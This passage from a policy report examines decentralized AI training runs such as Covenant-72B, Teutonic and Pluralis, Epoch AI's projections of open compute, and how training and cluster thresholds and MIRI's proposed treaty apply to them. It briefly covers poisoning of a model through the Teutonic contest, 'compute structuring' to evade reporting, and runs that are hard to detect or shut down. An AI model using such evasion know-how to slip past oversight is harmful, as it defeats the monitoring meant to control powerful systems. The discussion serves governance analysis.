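The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves replied the next day, saying he had no power to stop payments. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because, he said, the subnets were not running, and the sale had reduced payments to them just as anyone else's would have. He admitted to temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the network's upgrades.

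Within days, Steeves relaunched Subnet 3 as Teutonic. *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, an article on the pro-Bittensor news site TAO Daily, quotes him as saying that the old system, which he had originally written, held participants back by forcing them all to use the same hardware. He promised a model with a trillion parameters and warned people not to buy the subnet's token yet, because Dare still held the key that controlled it.

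BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that the trillion-parameter run would take place in May. It also described a proposal to make subnet owners lock up their tokens for months or years so they could not suddenly sell everything and leave.

By August, Teutonic had instead produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters through a contest rather than collective training. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the contest, which ran from 2 June to 10 August. Anyone could download the current best model, train it further on their own and submit the result as a challenge. The organisers tested both models on the same text and replaced the current best if the new one was better by a clear margin. Of 2,163 challenges, 203 succeeded.

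The contest deals with fake and copied work, because neither can beat the current champion. But it does not pool computing power, since every challenger has to train the whole model alone. Work that doesn't win is wasted, and more than 90% of challenges failed. The contest also makes poisoning easier, because the winner of a Teutonic challenge supplies every number in the new model, whereas a saboteur in Covenant-72B could influence only a small part of each update.

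Dendrite Holdings reports an MMLU score of 75.3%, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, and a higher average over 11 benchmarks (62.3% against 57.6%). Nobody had reproduced these scores when it published them. In its description, Dendrite doesn't name the training data or say whether anyone checked it for benchmark questions. This matters because participants in the contest choose their own data and earn money for winning.

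Covenant AI said in April that it would continue its work outside Bittensor. Some people who worked on training at Templar have since moved to another open project, according to OpenAgents' *OAPN #3*.

### How democratic are these runs?

Lidin and colleagues present Covenant-72B as proof that fully democratized training is possible. Anyone could take part without permission, and anyone can now download the model and use it freely. Both differ from how large companies work.

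Most people could not afford the hardware, however. BlockEden.xyz writes that the participants used home internet connections. The speeds were similar to those of a good home line, but a server with eight B200s is data-centre equipment that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. At least 70 accounts contributed to the run, but the number of people behind them is unknown because one person can open several accounts and accounts can change hands.

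Pluralis's runs come closer to using ordinary people's computers, but the company supplied much of the hardware itself. Early in the Pluralis-8B run, the company's dashboard showed total computing power equal to about 28 H100s. Pluralis operated 92% of it, and outside participants supplied the equivalent of about two H100s. Training later sped up from 122,000 to 170,000 tokens per second. If outsiders provided the whole increase, their share rose to about a third.

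Many homes could not have met the entry requirements. Pluralis set a minimum of 200 Mbps after testing, while the desktop computers in SpeedOf.Me's results upload at 39 Mbps. Some outside machines were not in homes, since participants could also rent them from cloud companies and online marketplaces.

The organisers also made the important choices. Covenant AI chose the training text, the model design and the learning rates, and Pluralis did the same for its runs. Teutonic let participants train on whatever they liked, but the organisers still chose the text used to decide who won.

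Participants in Covenant-72B paid for their own hardware and received tokens, so a fall in the token price makes the work less profitable even if they do it just as well. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, Covenant AI's team acknowledged in an online session that the token price and the cost of B200s left participants little room to improve their methods, and that performance did not keep rising as it had in earlier, smaller runs.

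Pluralis wants to pay contributors differently, by letting them charge for use of the model and share the income. This depends on no participant ever holding the whole model, so that nobody can copy it and leave. In Pluralis-8B, splitting the model protected it from outsiders but not from Pluralis, which ran the first and last stages and stored copies of the ones in between. Avraham and colleagues say that the run was not decentralized and that running without a central organiser remains a goal.

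Other start-ups have also turned to improving existing models. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model that the company made by adapting an existing 36-billion-parameter model on Psyche. The machines were in data centres and connected over the internet.

Prime Intellect trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster. It released the 106-billion-parameter model in November 2025. The company started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, and trained it further on 512 Nvidia H200 chips. Those chips have the computing power of about 512 H100s, while the 160 B200s used for Covenant-72B, the largest open pretraining run, were equal to about 360. One cluster therefore gave Prime Intellect more computing power than Covenant-72B gathered from all its participants. Using one cluster also avoided slow connections, dropouts and the need to check strangers' work, which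 probably explains the choice.

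## How much computing power could be brought together

Covenant-72B, the largest open pretraining run so far, used about a thousandth of the compute that went into Grok 4. To close that gap, an open network would need enough machines and training methods that still work on frontier-size models. In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that the methods would probably work but that open networks were unlikely to gather enough machines this decade.

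### Whether the methods would work

Epoch AI starts from INTELLECT-1, which took 6 × 10^22 FLOP and reduced communication only by taking 100 local steps between exchanges and sending 8-bit numbers. Using 4 bits and sending a quarter of the entries would make each message about eight times smaller, so the same connections could support a model eight times larger. That model would also need eight times as much text, so training it would take 64 times the compute. If the machines also trained during exchanges, the model could double in size, which would increase the compute another fourfold.

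Multiplying these figures gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Going further depends on stronger compression, faster connections or combinations of methods that nobody has tried at scale, and Epoch AI accepts that some of these will fail. The training run for Covenant-72B, a much larger model than INTELLECT-1, has since confirmed part of the argument by losing a smaller share of its time to data exchanges.

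Memory may be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model takes 16,000 GB of memory, so every worker would need about a dozen of the eight-B200 servers that Covenant-72B's participants used. Smaller machines could split the model in a pipeline, but they would have to compress the activations heavily, and the evidence that this works is mixed. An open run of frontier size therefore looks feasible if each participant owns a small cluster, but doubtful if participants only have a graphics card at home.

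### How fast open runs are growing

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest open runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year, and a gap of size G would close in log G / log 4 years. A thousandfold gap would take 5 years to close, and the 1,700-fold gap between Grok 4 and Consilience, the largest open run at the time, would take 5.4. Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which would be mid-2031.

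Neither trend seems likely to last that long. If they did, a frontier run in mid-2031 would take about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, or more than a billion H100s working for 100 days. That is about 70 times the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025, and the open network would need the same number again. Open runs also grew quickly because they started small. A project with 40 volunteers can grow 20-fold by finding 760 more, which is much easier than finding another few hundred thousand.

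Open training has already fallen behind the trend. Twenty-fold growth from Consilience's 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B reached 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, only 1.7 times Consilience's total, and the Pluralis runs that followed were much smaller.

The gap in speed is also wider than Epoch AI reported. It put the effective throughput of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 300 times below that of a frontier data centre. But figures from Lidin and colleagues imply about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, because an average of 16.9 participants each contributed 11.8 million tokens every 21 minutes. That makes the gap more than 4,000-fold. Epoch AI's 9 × 10^17 is probably an error, since its estimate of how far such networks could still grow only makes sense if they start near 9 × 10^16.

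One donor can currently provide more computing power than a whole network of participants. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run that began in September with compute donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. That would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B used. Open Athena calls the run open because the project publishes its code, experiments and training logs, but it did not have to recruit strangers' machines.

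### What other networks have gathered

To estimate how large an open network could become, Epoch AI looked at two existing networks and at the world's idle AI chips.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined at the time. Running at that rate for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 and Llama 3.

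This is less impressive by the standards of current hardware, because about 8,000 H100s would do the same amount of training. The comparison is also generous in two ways. Folding@home peaked in 2020, when people were donating computer time to pandemic research, and a start-up's language model may not attract as much donated time for 100 days. Each volunteer's computer could also run its own small simulation, without holding a large model or waiting for other computers. But home graphics cards have become much faster since then, so the same number of volunteers could supply more computing power today.

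Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will buy when a network pays them. Its machines make about 943 × 10^18 guesses per second at a mathematical puzzle. The mining company IREN put the cost of each 10^18 guesses per second at $30 million, so the network's machines are worth about $30 billion. That would pay for roughly one gigawatt of AI data centres, which could complete a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

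But miners could not use their present machines for this, since Bitcoin chips can only make these guesses. The $30 billion measures how much investment a token can attract. Bitcoin also has advantages over a training network. Miners barely need to communicate, and anyone can check a winning guess almost instantly, whereas Covenant-72B needed a scoring system that a careful saboteur could probably get past. Miners do have plenty of electricity, enough to draw about 14 gigawatts at the efficiency IREN assumed. If they switched to AI chips, though, much of the new capacity would probably be in large industrial sites like IREN's, which are more like ordinary data centres than a network of volunteers.

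Idle chips are, in theory, the largest source. Training Grok 4 in 100 days would take nearly 200,000 H100s, just over 1% of the world's stock in late 2025. If scattering the work across thousands of workers made it six times less efficient, the run would need about 7% of that stock. Most idle chips belong to companies that can rent them out or, with methods like Decoupled DiLoCo, add them to their own training runs. Universities and other institutions also have underused chips, but *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) points out that these sit behind firewalls and run incompatible software that no single operator controls.

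Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that open runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present compute, and that the current rate of growth could last three to six years. But at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8 years. Open networks growing that fast would reach these limits well before the projected catch-up in 2031.

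### Where the frontier is now

Epoch AI measured the gap against Grok 4, but some leading models have needed much less compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates had typically been too high. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

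| Run or scenario | FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Marin's 535-billion-parameter model | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| Folding@home's peak, kept up for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 | 40 |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 200 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 |
| A network with Bitcoin's budget | 3 × 10^27 | 6,000 |
| Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt scenario | 5 × 10^28 | 100,000 |

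Most of the new Claude models therefore took at most about 200 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B, and the multiple is smaller for those that used well under 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the first Fable model took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 600 times as much as Covenant-72B, and that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 3,000 times as much.

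An open network that reached 10^26 FLOP would still not produce a model as good as Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic's methods are largely secret, so outsiders using the same compute would get a weaker model. They would also need comparable training data and reinforcement learning. A model's compute total may also leave out compute that contributed to it. Nesov suspects that one Claude model learned partly from a larger one, whose training would not be counted in the smaller model's total.

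Scattered training adds its own compute penalty, though perhaps a small one when there are few workers. On Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks, INTELLECT-1 roughly matches Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with similar compute. With thousands of workers, under the naive estimate of a sixfold penalty, matching a centralized run of 10^26 FLOP would take 6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1,250 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

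### One company, many sites

The largest companies already have the machines and mainly need sites with enough power to run them. In Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run, each of the 23 sites draws 300 to 800 megawatts from a gas plant with spare capacity. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2% of the electricity it could in a year. Together, the sites would hold about 51,000 server racks with 3.7 million chips. Running at 30% of their peak speed, the chips could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI uses the plants to show roughly where power is available and does not expect these specific plants to supply it.

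The plan needs links of 6 petabits per second because the sites exchange gradients at every step. With 100 local steps between exchanges and the same 5% allowance for delays, 46 terabits per second would be enough, less than a quarter of the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But the whole network costs only $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for the buildings and racks. If local steps made training even 1% less efficient, the lost computing would be worth $2.4 billion, about six times the cost of the network. A company of this size might adopt DiLoCo to avoid waiting years for permits to lay new cables, or to keep training when a site fails, but it would not do so just to save on fibre.

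No company has announced a run on this scale, but several parts of such a system exist. Microsoft finished the first data centre at its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in June 2026 (WisBusiness, *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant*, 2026). This is one of the sites that Microsoft has been linking across states. The company's expansion includes 88 new data centres (Hess, *Microsoft's AI buildout*, 2026). Smaller customers can now buy a similar arrangement. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centres 83 km apart over 12 strands of fibre and runs them as one cluster.

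Distance still causes engineering problems. *ScaleAcross* (2026) notes that RoCEv2, a standard that lets chips read each other's memory directly over a network, works well inside a cluster but does not extend naturally over long distances. Some developers are still planning giant single campuses. Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, says its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI argues that a single campus is also a safer choice in the long run, because it can run any training method, while scattered sites can run only those that need little communication. Epoch AI expects companies to spread a run across regions mainly when they need more than 10 gigawatts.

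### The limits of adding chips

Even in one building, adding chips eventually stops helping. When more chips share a training step, each has less arithmetic to do, and moving data takes up a larger share of the time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024) estimates that three-month runs become inefficient above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP and impossible above 2 × 10^31 with the hardware and methods of the time, however many chips a developer buys.

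This upper limit comes from latency. A model with P parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter in batches of B tokens, needs 20P/B steps. If the chips split up individual matrix multiplications, they have to exchange results about four times per layer in every step. With L layers and a delay of t per exchange, a step takes at least 4·L·t. All the steps have to fit into the total training time T, so

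P ≤ T·B / (80·L·t)

For a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, by the formula C = 120P².

Bigger batches raise both limits because the run needs fewer steps. If batches can grow with the amount of training data as quickly as Zhang and colleagues found in 2024, training stays efficient up to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. The 10-gigawatt plan depends on bigger batches, of 1.1 billion tokens, because its 5 × 10^28 FLOP are above the original efficiency limit.

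DiLoCo could help here too. With four workers, it worked well with batches 3.3 times larger, which under the formula above would allow 3.3 times as many parameters and therefore about 11 times as much compute. Nobody has tested whether this advantage holds for models thousands of times larger.

### Who gains more

Low-communication methods make the biggest difference to small networks, which could not train a large model together without them. The largest owners could lay more fibre instead. But the methods do not add any chips, and owners of large data centres lose less by using them because they need far fewer workers. Large owners can also gain a lot from small improvements. If better handling of failures made the 10-gigawatt system 5% more productive, the gain would be worth about $12 billion in equipment, far more than any open network has gathered.

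The methods may matter most to organisations between these extremes. About 39,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the compute of a recent Claude model, in 100 days. Ten partners could therefore do it with about 4,000 H100s each, or 6,000 if scattered training raised the requirement by half, as it did with eight workers in small models. They would need good connections and a reason to trust each other, but not thousands of volunteers. Cloud companies, research institutes and governments can own clusters of that size, which is about a fiftieth of the size of the biggest data centres of late 2025.

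## What scattered training does to limits on training compute

Training a large model across ten clusters takes at least as much compute as training it in one place. A limit on a training run's total compute therefore still applies to scattered training, but a limit on cluster size may not. Existing laws and proposals use both kinds of limit, and some proposals would also have governments track individual chips.

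To compare them, imagine a run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's. Ten sites in different regions, each with 20,000 H100s, train for 100 days and synchronize with DiLoCo.

### Limits on a training run

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model normally counts as a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

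The Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to include. Developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If they made the model by merging or averaging weights (parameters), they should count the compute used to train all of those weights. This closely matches DiLoCo's averaging, so the ten sites count as one run, at 50 times the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

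The organiser of an open run may not know how busy strangers' chips were, but the guidelines accept an estimate from the number of parameters and tokens, with a margin of error of 30%. Developers who train on generated text that is not public must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute used for text they threw away. This rule would probably cover the failed attempts that volunteers produced for INTELLECT-2. The outer gradients that Covenant-72B's validator left unused probably would not count, because they never changed the model.

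A threshold on total compute is effectively slightly stricter for scattered training. If scattered training needs 1.5 times as much compute for the same performance, a scattered model that just reaches a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is only as good as one trained in a single place with 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the whole training run. The imagined run is five times over it, although each site contributes only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three states' laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

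The EU can now enforce its threshold with penalties. Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, and European Parliament Research expects it to take full effect only in 2028 (*AI Act*, 2025), but the rules for general-purpose models already apply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

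These powers help only if the Commission knows about the run. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the EU's Joint Research Centre, treats checking a declared figure and looking for undeclared runs as separate problems. It discusses methods such as comparing different estimates of the compute, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. A run on scattered chips is harder to find by monitoring large clusters, even though the legal definition still covers it.

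### Limits on a cluster

President Biden's executive order 14110 of 2023 included a limit of this kind. Harned explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that owners had to report any data centre with 100 Gbps networking and a maximum capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 100,000 H100s. In the imagined run, each site has a fifth of that capacity, so none would have had to be reported, although together they have twice the limit.

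A separate requirement to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would still have applied. But the order's definition of models that could be useful for malicious cyber activity covered only those trained in a single data centre above the limit. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same figures for speed and capacity but did not require the chips to be in one data centre. Ten sites with links above 100 Gbps could therefore have counted as one cluster. Sites with slower links might not have counted, and low-communication methods are designed to work over slower links.

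The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligent AI until developers can make it safe, has proposed a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would also ban groups of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power outside monitored facilities.

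Under the treaty's definition, chips belong to one cluster if any of these conditions holds:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between their host machines have a total bandwidth above 25 Gbps.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

Each site in the imagined run exceeds the limit by a factor of 1,250 on its own. The condition about machines working together also covers small machines with slow connections. It would have covered Pluralis-8B, whose machines together had the computing power of about 28 H100s early in the run, even though most outside participants used consumer cards. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the treaty's designers wanted a limit that ordinary individuals would never exceed by accident. Yet if someone joined a large open run with a gaming computer, that computer could become part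 of a covered cluster.

The treaty would also have governments find existing chips and track new ones. For this purpose, only the number of chips matters. The 200,000 H100s in the imagined run make up more than 1% of the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025, whether they are in one building or ten.

| Rule | What it measures | The imagined ten-site run |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Total training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Covered, at 50 times the threshold |
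| California's SB 53 | Total training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Covered, at 5 times the threshold |
| Order 14110's cluster rule (revoked) | One data centre with 10^20 FLOP/s and 100 Gbps networking | Not covered |
| SB 1047's cluster definition (vetoed) | The same capacity and speed, without the single-site condition | Depends on the links between sites |
| MIRI's cluster limit (proposed) | More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, with fast links or working together | Every site covered |
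| Chip tracking (proposed) | The number and location of chips | All 200,000 chips counted |

### Who is responsible for an open run

The AI Act's duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it on the EU market under their own name. If a collaborative or consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it decides case by case and may treat the group itself as the provider instead.

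If the models from the open runs so far came under EU law, a specific company would probably be the provider. For Covenant-72B, that company would be Covenant AI, which chose the training text and the design and announced the finished model. Covenant-72B was trained with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 at which the Commission expects a text model to count as general-purpose, but far below the threshold for systemic risk. Providers of such models have to respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, but they do not need to keep the full technical documentation if the model is free and open-source.

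To qualify for this exemption, a developer has to publish the model's parameters and let people use the model for free. Pluralis would not qualify if it carries out its plan to let contributors charge for a model that none of them holds in full.

Responsibility is harder to assign when many people modify a model in turn. In the Teutonic contest, 203 challengers successively replaced the current best model with an improved one. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if they use more than a third of the original's training compute. Most winners probably used far less. But the compute used to produce the weights they started from still counts towards the total, so a long series of small improvements could take a model past 10^25 FLOP. The organisers, who ran the contest and published the result, would then be the most obvious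 provider.

A run with no organiser would be a more serious problem. The Commission could call the whole group the provider, but it would have difficulty fining anonymous participants in many countries.

### What becomes harder to control

Kryś and colleagues warn that scattered training could help developers avoid oversight, spread powerful capabilities, and make runs harder to detect and stop.

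"Compute structuring" means dividing a training run among several cloud providers so that none of them handles a reportable amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to financial structuring, in which people split transactions to avoid money-laundering rules. Structuring does not make a run legal where the law limits total compute, because the total stays the same. But it could defeat checks by cloud companies, since each one knows only what its own customers do. Companies could close that gap by sharing information. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that work on identity checks and workload monitoring was too slow, though they were unsure how likely anyone was to try structuring.

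The spread of capabilities would matter more if companies stopped releasing models for download, because open training would then offer another way to get a model without a company's restrictions. Open training has developed more slowly than its supporters hoped. When Kryś and colleagues wrote, Prime Intellect aimed to match OpenAI's o3 model by the end of 2025, but it trained its next large model in a single cluster. Someone who wants an unrestricted model can still get a better one by downloading a model that a company trained in an ordinary data centre.

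Kryś and colleagues recommend judging open training by the risk it adds to what already exists. They also point out benefits, such as wider control over AI and training on private data that never leaves its owner. They do not say whether the spread of capabilities would be good or bad overall.

Scattered training is hard to detect because most monitoring proposals assume large, identifiable data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if scattered training keeps growing, governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade. For now, a scattered run of that size would need either a few large sites, which are easy to detect, or far more participants than any open run has attracted.

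Stopping a training run or shutting down a finished model may also become harder. Some control remains after a model's parameters are published, because serving the model to large numbers of people still takes specialized chips, most of them in data centres. But if participants both trained and ran a model over a network with no central service, there would be no obvious place to intervene. Long, writing about open training in 2024, recognised the lack of a way to shut a model down as a problem but had no clear solution.

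Today's open runs have weak points. Covenant-72B depended on its validator, and Pluralis could have ended its run by turning off its own machines. Gossip methods could remove the need for a central exchange of data, but participants would still have to agree on software, training text and settings.

### Why Dean Ball expects thresholds to fail

The policy writer Dean Ball argued broadly against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047. He wrote that compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more small developers over time. If legislators raise the threshold to exempt those developers, it misses newer models that do more with less compute. Scattered training adds another problem, because if data centres must identify only their largest customers, an evader can work out from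 the rule how much compute to use at each one without being identified.

Ball also argues that progress on these methods is likely because almost everyone in AI wants it. Chinese developers have an extra reason to want it, since they have to work around export controls. He worries that trying to control development would drive it out of sight, and would rather governments prepare institutions for technology they cannot control.

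In 2024, Ball was unsure whether a training run could span data centres with different owners or use different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B and Google's tests with mixed chips have since shown that both are possible. He also thought training on millions of home computers was unlikely, and nobody has come close to doing it.

Ball's argument about splitting a run is strongest against rules for individual data centres or cloud companies. It is weaker against the EU's threshold, which applies to the run's total compute and does not depend on any one site's operator noticing. How much this matters depends on what a threshold is for. Ball accepts that it can work as a temporary way to make the largest companies talk to the government, and he is not very worried that they would hide their runs. He doubts that it can bind someone determined to evade it.

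*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes an even more sceptical view to Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governments could regulate it only by controlling all such computing. This seems too strong for the largest runs, which need many thousands of specialized chips from a small number of suppliers. Governments can monitor those chips without controlling every computer.

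### How concentrated ownership helps

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate compute, told Transformer in 2025 that fears about scattered training were exaggerated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even if they spread it over many buildings, and governments can follow their chip purchases. Cloud companies also record how much computing their customers use, and they could share these records to catch anyone who divides a run among several providers.

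The imagined ten-site run shows why this argument is persuasive. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so 200,000 of them would cost more than $6 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. Few organisations could pay that, and even fewer could do so without being noticed.

Another part of the case has weakened. Transformer argued that a secret network of small data centres would need large fibre projects, which would be easy to spot. Low-communication methods reduce that need, as Google's run across four regions showed.

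Transformer also cautioned that reinforcement learning needs less communication and might be harder to monitor. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that researchers did not yet understand this kind of training well. Cursor has since spread reinforcement learning for Composer 2 over several regions, but through a commercial provider that knew who its customer was.

Concentrated ownership helps less when the threshold is low. The treaty's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, which fewer than 400 H100s, worth about $12 million, can reach in 100 days. Many universities, companies and government agencies could afford that. So Heim and Pilz can be right that governments can monitor frontier runs by watching a short list of companies, even though MIRI's much lower limit would take stronger measures to enforce.

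### How MIRI would strengthen its treaty

In simulations for MIRI, Rahman found that a group could in principle exceed any existing or proposed compute threshold by connecting many sites that are each too small to require monitoring. The original treaty already prohibited this, because it counted chips that work together as one cluster. But inspectors would have had little reason to visit small sites, and no easy way to prove that one of them belonged to a larger network.

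MIRI has therefore added a limit on memory. A site now has to register if its AI chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, even if their computing power is below the original limit. Restricting memory is useful because every worker needs enough of it to hold a full copy of the model, and splitting a copy between sites slows training.

MIRI estimates that under the new limit, secretly training a frontier model would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. These figures are rough because they are extrapolated. It is more certain that the limit would make secret training harder, since more sites mean more purchases to hide and more people who know about them. The limit would also affect some owners who only run existing models and have no plans to train one.

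Tracking chips would probably do more than any limit on individual sites, because a hidden run can use only the chips that the authorities haven't found. Scher and colleagues would start by tracking existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use and intelligence work. New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. Tracking alone still could not enforce the treaty's lowest limits, because about 400 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and that is only about one in 40,000 of the world's AI chips, counted as H100-equivalents.

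For this reason, MIRI combines tracking with other measures. The treaty would reward and protect researchers who report illegal runs. A scattered network would need technicians to install and repair machines at every site, and any of them could report it. The United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and evidence from one site might lead to the others. Rahman also recommends forensic accounting to trace the money spent on the hardware.

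Other tools would help inspectors at sites they already know about. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes software that recognises training from a chip's power and memory use, without reading the data on it. A separate device would record coded fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that inspectors could later check its owner's declarations. In the imagined run, tools like these could reveal that all ten sites were training, despite claims that they were serving customers.

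MIRI concludes that nobody could be confident of keeping a large scattered run secret from all these measures. That is plausible, but it is a judgement that rests on no trial. Most of the measures, particularly inspections in other countries, also depend on the treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to agree to it.

### Strong models below the threshold

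Better algorithms also weaken compute thresholds, because they let developers train equally capable models with less compute. A strong model can therefore fall below a fixed threshold even if its developer trains it in a single building.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^24 in three years, below both the EU's and California's thresholds. This already seems to be a practical problem, since by Kaplan's figures most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP.

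Developers can also make a small model more capable by training it on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Harned gives the example of a company that trains a large model, never offers it in the EU, and uses its outputs to train a smaller one that stays under the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* adds that developers can improve results by using more compute when they run a model, which a threshold on training compute may not cover.

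For these reasons, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using thresholds only to decide which models need a closer look. The AI Act allows for this, because the Commission can classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk and must update the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

It is less clear whether to raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability becomes steadily harder. A threshold for the top models has to rise if frontier runs continue to grow, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve.

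The remedies for scattered training do not solve this problem. A limit on memory or a register of chips can reveal hidden hardware, but not how capable a small model is. Lowering a threshold brings more models under the law but does not help find the machines. Progress in algorithms also makes scattered runs harder to police, because a hidden network needs fewer chips to reach the same capability. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict some research on algorithms as well as training runs, a much more intrusive policy.

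### The bills before Congress

Three bills in the US Congress as of December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate the most advanced models and block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about a training run across ten sites as easily as one in a single building.

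The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The version introduced in July set different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These duties would still cover a large company that spreads its training over many sites, because the company stays the same size. They could miss a large open run if the organiser is a small start-up and other people own the machines.

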